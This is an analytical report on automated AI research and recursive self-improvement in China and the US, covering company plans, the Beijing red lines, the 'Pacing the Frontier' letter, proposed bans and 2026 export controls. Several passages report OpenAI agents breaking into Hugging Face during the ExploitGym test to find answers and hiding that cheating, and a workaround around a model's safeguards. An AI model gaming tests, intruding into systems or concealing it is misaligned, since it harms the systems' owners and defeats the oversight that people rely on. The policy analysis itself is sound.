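DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seldom gives interviews, and the fullest account of his plans is a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in May 2026. Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) reproduced it with a warning that the text came from speech-recognition software and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Yao (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, could not find the original recording. However, an institutional investor in DeepSeek told Li and Wen (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, that the content was genuine. The general argument is therefore probably reliable, but some of the numbers may be wrong.

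Liang described the path to AGI as a staircase. Models learned to reason step by step in 2025 and to work as agents in 2026. The next step is continual learning, which would let a model learn on the job as an employee does. According to *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a collection of his remarks, he expects a gradual singularity after that, in which models can do everything people can, including develop more advanced AI. Robots would be the last step.

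Liang wants DeepSeek's next model to help with the company's own development. He said its first purpose was to be useful to DeepSeek's staff rather than to the public, because this was the fastest way to reach AGI. He also said that AI no longer lacks taste or intuition, only the ability to keep learning. If he is right, one technical advance could remove the main obstacle to automated research. But OpenAI's staff criticized their agents' research taste, and if that problem persists, a model that learned continually might still pursue the wrong questions.

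Qu Ao, a former member of ByteDance's Seed research team, is more sceptical. In ifeng's *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* (2026), he describes RSI as a point where several lines of research meet, but calls it a gimmick for now. Agents can read code, change it, run it and try again for long periods, which makes self-improvement a practical engineering problem for the first time. But he thinks only partial loops work so far. His view is not necessarily ByteDance's.

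Other Chinese companies have automated parts of their research and development without talking about superintelligence. Zhao cites the video company Kuaishou, whose AgentX system uses agents to propose changes, write the code and help test new versions against old ones on live users. Like Meta's work on Facebook's algorithm, this may improve only a product.

Chinese universities are building such systems too. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes an agent system that carries out AI research from start to finish. It works much like AlphaEvolve but adds a store of existing knowledge for the search to start from and an analyser that studies experimental results. In controlled comparisons, it outperformed earlier evolutionary systems. A model design it discovered also worked for predicting how drugs interact with their targets.

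The paper envisages human scientists becoming "the definers of problems" while AI searches for solutions. In that arrangement, AI would still be assisting human researchers. But a university laboratory can build and publish such a system, so a few companies are unlikely to keep the methods of automated research to themselves. The largest companies' advantage will depend more on how many experiments they can afford to run.

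### The shortage of computing power

Liang blames China's lag in AI mainly on a lack of computing power. ifeng Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) summarizes his estimate that DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-class chips, is 12 to 18 months behind the United States, and is trying to catch up using a twentieth of the computing power. That ratio would imply that a leading American company has about 400,000 such chips. Huxiu's summary gives the difference only as an order of magnitude, so these figures are rough.

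If Liang's estimate is right, the United States already has the lead that Anthropic wants it to lock in, and Anthropic's policy would mainly preserve that lead. Liang hopes to narrow the gap to six months or even three, according to *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026).

A shortage of chips would hold back automated research even more than human research. Human researchers need chips to run experiments, but automated researchers also need them to run themselves. If the leader ran 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, a company with a twentieth of the computing power could run only 500 copies of the same model, and would have a twentieth as much computing power left for their experiments. DeepSeek might therefore build an automated researcher as capable as OpenAI's and still fall further behind.

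Alibaba has more money than DeepSeek but faces shortages too. *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* (Ye, 2026) quotes Wu as saying that global shortages in the datacenter supply chain are limiting the growth of computing power. Wang Zhaoyang, who manages Alibaba's datacenters, said in August 2026 that almost none of the company's AI chips were idle. Alibaba had spent 190 billion of its planned 380 billion yuan by the middle of the year, about halfway through the spending period. It aims to have more than 20 gigawatts of datacenter capacity by 2032, up from the 5 or 6 that Goldman Sachs estimates it has now.

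The shortage gives Chinese companies a particular reason to automate engineering. Developers have written much of the world's AI software for Nvidia's chips, and adapting it to Chinese chips takes a lot of skilled work. Qwen3.8-Max did some of this work in the T-Head experiment, and Hu reports that DeepSeek is exploring similar uses of AI. If models become good at this work, they could weaken the effect of American export controls by making Chinese chips more useful. They would do less to raise production of those chips, which Liang considers the real bottleneck.

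Some leaders of China's AI industry seem to doubt that it will overtake the United States soon. In January 2026, representatives of Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Zhipu (which makes the GLM models) appeared together at an event. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) reports an assessment from the event that China had at most a 20% chance of taking the lead.

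### Open weights and a unilateral lead

Liang says that DeepSeek will publish even its strongest model. If it does, its lead over other companies could last only until that model's release. He thinks AI could become such a large part of the economy that anyone who tries to monopolize the benefits will be left behind.

Publishing an automated researcher would be a strange way for DeepSeek to seek dominance, because it might help competitors more than DeepSeek itself. An American company with twenty times the computing power could run twenty times as many copies and use them to build its own next model. It would still lack DeepSeek's training data and perhaps its research tools, but it would have the trained model, which is very expensive to produce.

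Other Chinese companies have been less consistent about openness. Alibaba published many smaller models but kept its most capable Max models closed from January 2025 until it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. MiniMax first offered M2.7 as a proprietary model, which VentureBeat saw as a sign that Chinese start-ups were becoming more closed. Its weights appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 11 April 2026, according to NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7* (2026).

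Companies can therefore reverse their release policy from one model to the next. An AI that could do research without people would be more valuable than anything they have released, which would give them their strongest reason yet to stop publishing. A rival government would be unwise to treat past releases as a guarantee that they will continue.

Open release also makes sabotage less useful. A state can disable a datacenter, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. If a state feared that an automated researcher would escape human control or help terrorists, it would have to act before the developer published the weights. Openness makes domination by one country less likely, but it does not reduce the danger of losing control and may increase it.

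### How Chinese plans might look from Washington

An American official would probably find Alibaba's experiment more worrying than MiniMax's. Qwen3.8-Max worked on its own training for a month, while M2.7's longest unsupervised project changed only the tools around a model. But Alibaba improved an existing model and has not shown that its AI can design the next one, so neither company has crossed MAIM's threshold.

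Wu, like Zuckerberg, openly aims at superintelligence, but he presents it as a source of scientific advances and cloud revenue. Neither Wu nor Liang has proposed using AI for military superiority, as Amodei has. Goldman Sachs expects Alibaba to pay for its datacenters with profits, cash and new financing, which makes the project look commercial. However, the US government may care more about the Chinese government's influence over Alibaba than about who pays.

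The chip shortage should make the United States less afraid that a Chinese company will suddenly pull ahead. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because a company that is behind can still make a dangerous mistake, and may be tempted to do fewer safety checks. MiniMax's vision of full autonomy includes automating evaluation, the stage at which people would have the best chance of noticing that a new model was unsafe.

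## Requests and bills to restrain automated AI research

Some people who do this research, along with some scientists and politicians, want governments to be able to restrain it. In March 2024, a group of Western and Chinese experts meeting in Beijing said that AI should not improve itself without human approval. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research. That September, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would ban any AI able to do such research. The three proposals differ widely in where they would set the limit, and only the Beijing one resembles the limit in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

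### The Beijing red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which Chinese and Western experts discuss the dangers of advanced AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) says the Safe AI Forum hosted the second one with the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that 24 people signed the resulting statement, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Other signatories included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs; Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University; the leaders of the Beijing Academy; and some UK government officials.

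IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposed five red lines, covering autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks and deception. Under the first, no AI "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", which would include a model building its successor.

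This rule requires human assistance as well as approval. Ordinary assisted research easily meets both requirements. A supervisor who approved whatever an automated researcher recommended would meet only the approval requirement, so the Beijing rule is stricter than OpenAI's promise of human supervision. Alibaba's experiment with Qwen3.8-Max is harder to classify. People approved it by starting the run, but they reportedly took no part in the 33 cycles of training that followed. Whether it crossed the red line depends on whether supplying the chips counts as assistance.

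The rule also concerns what a system can do, whereas MAIM's line is an activity. Read literally, it would forbid a model that could improve itself without human help, even if its developer never let it. Such a rule is hard to verify, since a model that fails to improve itself in one test might succeed with better tools or more time. IDAIS's later statement from Venice, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, would require developers to show their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross such lines, while under MAIM a rival has to find the evidence itself.

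Like Hendrycks and colleagues a year later, the Beijing signatories looked to the Cold War for a precedent, but they drew a different lesson. They credited cooperation between scientists and governments with helping to prevent nuclear war, and they wanted the red lines to be a basis for similar cooperation on AI. Their statement was not binding. Fu Ying's signature suggests that at least one person with long experience of Chinese diplomacy found a limit on self-improvement acceptable, but she had left office and did not sign on her government's behalf.

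### Pacing the Frontier

The company employees published their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026, and the blogger thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argue that society may therefore need a way to gain time, but that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

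The AI leaders' only request is that Washington back an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) notes that they want only the ability to slow development if necessary, not a stop or a pause. They do not specify what the tools would be, who would use them or what would trigger their use. The statement therefore identifies an activity that may need restraint but sets no red line that a company could breach.

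In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on the first day, when it had 1,134 entries. Of these signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 elsewhere. Google and Meta are far larger than the other two companies, so support was much more concentrated at Anthropic and OpenAI than it appears from the raw numbers. Almost a quarter of the signatories, 267, withheld their names. The software developer Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

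Many of those who signed run the research they want governments to be able to slow. The signatories include Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, Kaplan and Clark among them. Pachocki and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, signed from OpenAI, as did Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Jasjeet Sekhon, the Google DeepMind strategy chief who had called self-improvement a key part of the case for spending on AI, also signed.

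The day after publication, Sam Altman told reporters at the Capitol that OpenAI had helped to word the statement and that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He thought it was in everyone's interest to pace development as models became more capable. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that he and Pachocki had already proposed an international organisation in June that could slow frontier development when needed. Both OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the July statement, so a foreign government could reasonably treat it as close to company policy rather than a protest by staff.

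### Disagreements among the signatories

Seventy people left public comments on the first day, and these show that signatories could hold very different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful. Sawyer signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one that governments improvised in a crisis.

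Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was not sure automated research was the right thing, or the only thing, to pace, and he hoped any controls would not be excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced work into private systems that outsiders could not examine. Amodei's proposal to block deployment would also leave those private systems uncovered.

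Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, made the most detailed case for preparing early. She said pacing was a potentially extreme measure that might never be needed, but that nobody could safely invent it during an emergency. She wanted it to be based on measured risk rather than arbitrary thresholds, and cited ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit real software flaws. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's models were taking that test when they broke into Hugging Face, because they had inferred that it might host the answers.

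The comments on China are more relevant to MAIM. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought coordination among American companies could be straightforward and saw an arms race with China as the much larger threat. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, he recalled the fear before the first atomic test that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and he expected geopolitical rivalry to push people into similar gambles. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, supported the statement but wrote that the United States should keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that China had shown it wanted to collaborate on safety and that Americans should work with it.

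Some American politicians welcomed the petition. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) announced the New Jersey congressman's support within a week. But Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump, at the United Nations in September, repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, which suggests he has little enthusiasm for the international effort the employees had requested. He also told the assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was far ahead of China and would stay there.

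He spoke the week that Xi Jinping, China's president, made a state visit to Washington. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, used the occasion to call for an agreement with China on safety standards and basic inspections.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and unveiled the text on 23 September. They cited the attack on Hugging Face, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part and tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to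 submit plans before developing such systems and obtain approval before releasing them. Violations could in some cases bring up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the word to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would therefore ban much of what companies call AGI, as well as AI that is vastly better than people.

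A second prohibition in the bill is broader. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the abilities to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction, get around restrictions to hack into computers, and modify its own functions. Four of the five Beijing red lines have close counterparts on this list, but the bill lacks their exception for self-improvement with human approval and assistance.

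Whether the bill would outlaw today's AI-assisted research depends first on what "automate" means. If it means automating the whole process, no company has yet shown that it has such a system, because people still choose most research questions and judge the results. If automating part of the process is enough, the ban would cover OpenAI's research agents, Google's AlphaEvolve and probably MiniMax's M2.7. The bill also bans possession, so an American who had only downloaded M2.7's weights could be breaking the law.

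The alternative test, whether a system can "greatly accelerate" research, is also uncertain. According to Reason, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that AI's contribution to research explained most of the acceleration. If AI was responsible for just over half of the increase, it made progress about 50% faster. A court might or might not decide that this meets the "greatly accelerate" test, and progress on well-specified tasks is only part of AI research.

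The sponsors' description of the bill supports the broad interpretation. When they announced it, they said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so Reason argues that by their account the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already have. Using a good coding agent to improve a model could be a crime even if I. J. Good's intelligence explosion never occurs. The criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations, so it would be risky for a researcher to rely on the narrow interpretation.

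The bill's threshold is much lower than MAIM's, because the bill could ban assisted research as well as a recursion. It would be easier to enforce in one respect, since an inspector could test what a model can do without establishing how much people contributed to each decision. The bill also covers deployment inside a company, where a recursion would take place.

Some critics think any such ban would give up too many benefits. Daniel Castro, president of the technology policy think tank ITIF, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families (ITIF 2026). Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and he has spoken of his own hopes for medical breakthroughs. His reply is fair if the precursor list covers only a few frontier systems, but much weaker if the list covers any model that is good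 at AI research, since such a model might also be good at medical research.

Others object to a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. Roll Call reports that Casar responded by criticising voluntary commitments, saying that no other industry relies on companies' own tolerance for risk. This is a reason to make the rules mandatory, but it doesn't address what would happen if China carried on. The sponsors' answer is that the new department would work with the State Department to seek agreements banning superintelligence everywhere. Unlike Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down, the American pause would not depend on other countries joining.

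The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, as Cappelletti notes, but it has some support inside the AI companies. One supporter is Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who had also signed "Pacing the Frontier". In July he worried that his company was contributing to a dangerous race. By September he was endorsing a ban on superintelligence and said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

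### Casar's narrower proposal

Casar began to promote a smaller measure in November. He posted "Ban RSI" on X the day after METR published its estimate, and then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI) would be a priority for the next Congress. The bill would prevent RSI from continuing unchecked until people had better control of the situation. He thought it might even win Republican support.

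A bill of this kind could answer the main criticism of the larger one by leaving ordinary AI research alone, but only if it defined RSI. When asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to the earlier bill, which uses the term once without defining it. The definition would largely determine what the ban covered. OpenAI has used RSI to mean AI development that AI accelerates, and a ban on that would be about as broad as the precursor rule. If Congress used Lehane's definition, in which AI systems independently drive successive generations, no known project would be illegal, and the law would forbid roughly what MAIM is meant to deter.

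Khanna has planned a similar measure, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Both politicians present their restrictions as temporary, which may make them easier to pass. A temporary ban would also give companies a reason to keep preparing for RSI while it lasted, so a rival would want to know who could lift it and on what grounds.

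The Beijing wording might be a better starting point than either of OpenAI's definitions, because its test is what role humans play. Legislators would still have to specify how much assistance is enough. Otherwise, a company could comply by having an employee approve decisions that nobody had examined. Such a rule would be hard to draft, but it would address the shift that matters most for MAIM, from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them.

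### How a rival might interpret these proposals

A company determined to dominate the world would have little reason to ask for international restraints on its own research. "Pacing the Frontier" is therefore some evidence against reading the companies' plans as bids for dominance, particularly since people who direct those plans signed it. The evidence is fairly weak, because signing required almost no sacrifice and committed nobody to stop working. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning that month is better evidence of restraint, since it delayed models the company wanted to release, although a security failure had forced the pause.

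However, the admission that no company or country wants to slow down alone gives a rival reason to think that the research will probably continue unless governments reach an agreement, and that people in charge of it expect to automate it soon. If the Chinese government were already considering sabotage, it might conclude that it could not rely on American companies to stop on their own.

How alarming this is depends on what the companies and their governments would do if others slowed down. Axios compared the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In that case, public appeals achieve little without verification and penalties for cheating. But if each side would rather slow down when confident that the other would too, the obstacle is mistrust, and an open statement can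 help to remove it. Schulman signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination would become possible once people in both countries and at all the laboratories saw that the others wanted to slow down too.

The evidence on preferences is mixed. Anthropic has said it would expect to pause if its competitors verifiably did the same, which fits the more hopeful account. Its proposal to lock in a 12-to-24-month lead over China and Trump's promise to stay ahead fit the prisoner's dilemma better. A Chinese official would probably give Trump's words more weight than the employees', because Trump controls whether the United States takes part in any international effort.

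The employees' good intentions hardly matter to a government that mainly fears loss of control. More than a thousand insiders have told it that the danger is real and that the tools to manage it do not exist. Under MAIM's logic, such a government would be more willing to sabotage the research, but it would also have a strong reason to accept the joint effort the employees propose.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would reassure rivals far more if it became law, because the United States would be giving up even the capacity for an intelligence recursion without waiting for China to do the same. While it remains a proposal, it may have the opposite effect. Its sponsors have described automated research as a precursor to superintelligence and said that American models can already do it. A rival seeking to justify sabotaging an American laboratory could quote two members of Congress,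 even if the laboratory were still doing assisted research, which would not warrant sabotage under MAIM.

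## Whether a company's plan counts as a state's bid

MAIM is a theory about what states will do to one another, but the "AI Manhattan Projects" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe as already aiming for superintelligence belong to companies. The analogy is loose, since the US Army ran the original Manhattan Project with taxpayers' money to build a weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba raise their own money, choose their own research and sell the results. A government that wanted to treat one of their plans as a rival state's bid for dominance would have to decide how far the company's home state was responsible for it, or whether that mattered.

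### The legal test

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the usual legal rules in its *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, cited here from the Centre for International Law's unofficial copy. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them.

A state is always responsible for its own organs, such as its army and ministries. It is also responsible for a company when the company uses governmental powers granted to it by law. A private railway with police powers acts for the state when it arrests a passenger, but not when it sells a ticket. No American law gives OpenAI governmental powers over AI research, so the relevant rules are Articles 8 and 11. Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 covers conduct that a state "acknowledges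 and adopts" as its own.

Courts have interpreted both rules narrowly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to hold the United States responsible for everything the contras did, although it had given these Nicaraguan rebels large subsidies and other support. The court ruled this way because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they committed abuses. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a looser standard to organised armed groups, but it still required more than money and equipment.

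State ownership of a company isn't normally enough either. By these standards, a training run at OpenAI would become an act of the United States only if an official directed the work, not because the Pentagon was a customer or even because the government had bought shares.

Adoption also requires more than approval. In the standard example, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for the continuing occupation because its leaders had endorsed it and decided to prolong it. A president who praises an AI company has not done anything comparable.

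Even if a company's conduct is attributable to a state, the state is responsible only if that conduct also breaches an international obligation. No treaty forbids a state to automate AI research or build superintelligence, so the research would break no clear rule even if the US government ran OpenAI's laboratory. Sabotage of the laboratory by a rival's intelligence agency would be easier to condemn under international law. The agency is a state organ, so its government would be responsible for the damage and would probably have violated American sovereignty.

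### Why a rival might not wait for legal proof

Under MAIM, a government considering sabotage acts on its own estimate of future risk, whereas a court decides who was responsible for something that has already happened. The government would rarely have the evidence a court would want, since a state secretly directing a company would try to hide its instructions.

Ownership can also change faster than a rival can respond. A government that let a private company build superintelligence could afterwards buy the company's services, put officials in its laboratories or take it over. In the United States, the Defense Production Act already lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of others. A Chinese official might expect the US government to end up with the results of an intelligence recursion, even while accepting that the government did not order it.

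Ownership still matters. If a rival treated every private project as a state's, companies and governments would gain nothing by keeping research commercial, and MAIM's exemption for ordinary commercial AI would be useless. It is more sensible to ask whether a government sponsors, controls or restrains the work, though the answers can conflict. A government that restrains a company is not racing in the simplest sense, but it has shown that it could stop the company, so a rival can hold it partly responsible for whatever it later allows.

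### The American record

The clearest American proposal for a state bid came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence, which it described as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. That is close to what superintelligence means in MAIM. The government would have sponsored the programme and probably controlled it, but Congress did not set it up.

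Hendrycks and colleagues used the idea as an example of what they oppose. They argued that the project's site would be easy to spot by satellite and that China would not wait to take orders from whoever controlled the finished system. They thought that seeking security through a monopoly would provoke the hostility it was meant to overcome.

Stargate was less of a national project than it looked. President Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The companies said they intended to spend $500 billion over four years on datacenters for OpenAI. Trump offered to use emergency powers to help them get electricity, but the US government put in no money. Of the four initial shareholders, only MGX, from Abu Dhabi, was state-backed. The US government therefore provided only political sponsorship, and a rival would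 have found no sign that officials were directing the research.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 comes closer to MAIM's test of aim. It opens with Trump's statement that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Most of the plan covers more ordinary matters, such as faster permits for datacenters, exports of American AI to allies, and wider use of AI in the government and armed forces. It sets no goal of building superintelligence. The plan supports the industry in ways that would help any company that wanted to automate its research, but it does not require any company to do so.

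The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that the American plan and a Chinese one published days later both wrongly treat AI as a class of weapons that states could count and cap. That is an odd description of the American plan, which mainly aims to expand supply. But the institute offers a useful alternative, which is to see AI as a general-purpose technology and the rivalry as an industrial competition over chips, factories and talent. If that is right, state support for AI companies is no more a bid for superintelligence than support for steelmakers is a plan for war. However, the same chips can be switched from serving customers to running an intelligence recursion within a day.

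In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI. His order compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The state was sponsoring the programme, but for research in fields such as energy and materials. A foreign analyst who searched official documents for "Manhattan Project" would find the phrase applied to a programme quite different from the one the commission had proposed.

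Under the defence contracts of July 2025, the Pentagon bought access to the companies' models. This gave it some influence as a customer, but no authority over how the companies trained their next models. The contracts matter more as evidence of what the government would do with better models, because a rival can assume that the companies would offer a superintelligent system to the Pentagon too.

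### The 2026 release controls

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) attributed the American lead to the industry's talent and to the government's refusal to burden it with regulation. The order invited companies to give officials early access to their models. It expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), noted that the voluntary scheme still set up substantial procedures, including classified tests run by the National Security Agency and a review period before release.

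Ten days later, on 12 June, the government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban applied both inside and outside the United States, including to the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

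Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the company believed officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic, however, said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It argued that new frontier releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

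Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the directive. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

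Two White House offices requested, but did not order, that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got access at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW, the company said such a process should not become the long-term default.

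Shortly before the wider release on 9 July, a White House official denied that the government had cleared it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the official said that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies. This accurately described the executive order, but it is hard to reconcile with the events of the previous month. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that Lutnick had said his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. OpenAI had also just watched its main competitor lose its best products on a Friday evening, so its consent was less free than the word "voluntary" suggests.

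With these measures, Washington used more power to restrain an AI company than it had before. The measures do not amount to control under Article 8, because deciding who may use a finished model is different from directing how a company builds the next one. They also did little to slow automated research. The ban on foreign employees came closest, because it stopped some of Anthropic's researchers from using its best models, but it did not stop their American colleagues from continuing. OpenAI could still use GPT-5.6 internally while its customers waited for access.

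A Chinese official would therefore have seen the United States keep its strongest models away from foreigners while its companies went on using them. Sobhan reports that the administration was worried about misuse by military and intelligence agencies in countries including China and Russia. The Commerce Department's spokesman and Lutnick described the outcome as good for American leadership in AI. The CIA's director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, and after that the United States would find it hard to tell other governments that the models were a purely commercial matter. Some lawmakers in allied European countries called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch".

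The episode also makes it harder for the United States to argue later that it has little practical influence over what private laboratories do, as it could have before June 2026. It showed that the government can act within hours on what Anthropic says was only verbal evidence. If an American company began an intelligence recursion with the government's knowledge, a rival could reasonably regard the government's failure to intervene as a choice. That choice would not amount to adoption under Article 11, but a foreign intelligence service would probably give it more weight than a court would.

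However, the controls were too improvised to show a settled policy. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, July 2026) described two months in which the administration restricted and released models with few rules and little transparency. A government with a plan to reach superintelligence first probably wouldn't take its leading company's best model off the market over a disputed software workaround.

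### The Chinese record

China's national AI policy sets no date for superintelligence. The State Council's 2017 plan aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but more recent policy emphasises adoption. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. That August, the State Council published its "AI Plus" guidelines, which call for smart devices, agents and similar products to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Automating AI research would contribute little directly to these targets, which depend on widespread use of AI, such as factories using agents to schedule repairs.

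State money supports this policy and the supply of chips. A national AI investment fund created in early 2025 had 60 billion yuan, less than a sixth of what Alibaba alone planned to spend over three years. The government therefore sponsors the industry, but public records do not indicate that it is the main funder of Alibaba's work toward superintelligence.

The Party has more ways to control a company than American officials do. Companies must let Party members organise inside them, and state-linked investors hold small stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist intelligence work. Qwen3.8-Max's month of self-training would still not be an act of the Chinese state under the 2001 articles unless officials had directed the experiment. But an American analyst would be right to think that the Party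 could obtain the results if it wanted them. That analyst would have even less reason to rely on the company's formal independence than a Chinese analyst would have to rely on an American company's.

China also restrains its companies more formally than the United States does. Since 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their systems with the authorities. These rules mainly cover what an AI tells the public, and they exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public. An automated researcher used only inside Alibaba could therefore fall outside them. Both governments have focused much more on who may use a model than on what a company does with it in its own laboratory, where an intelligence recursion would happen.

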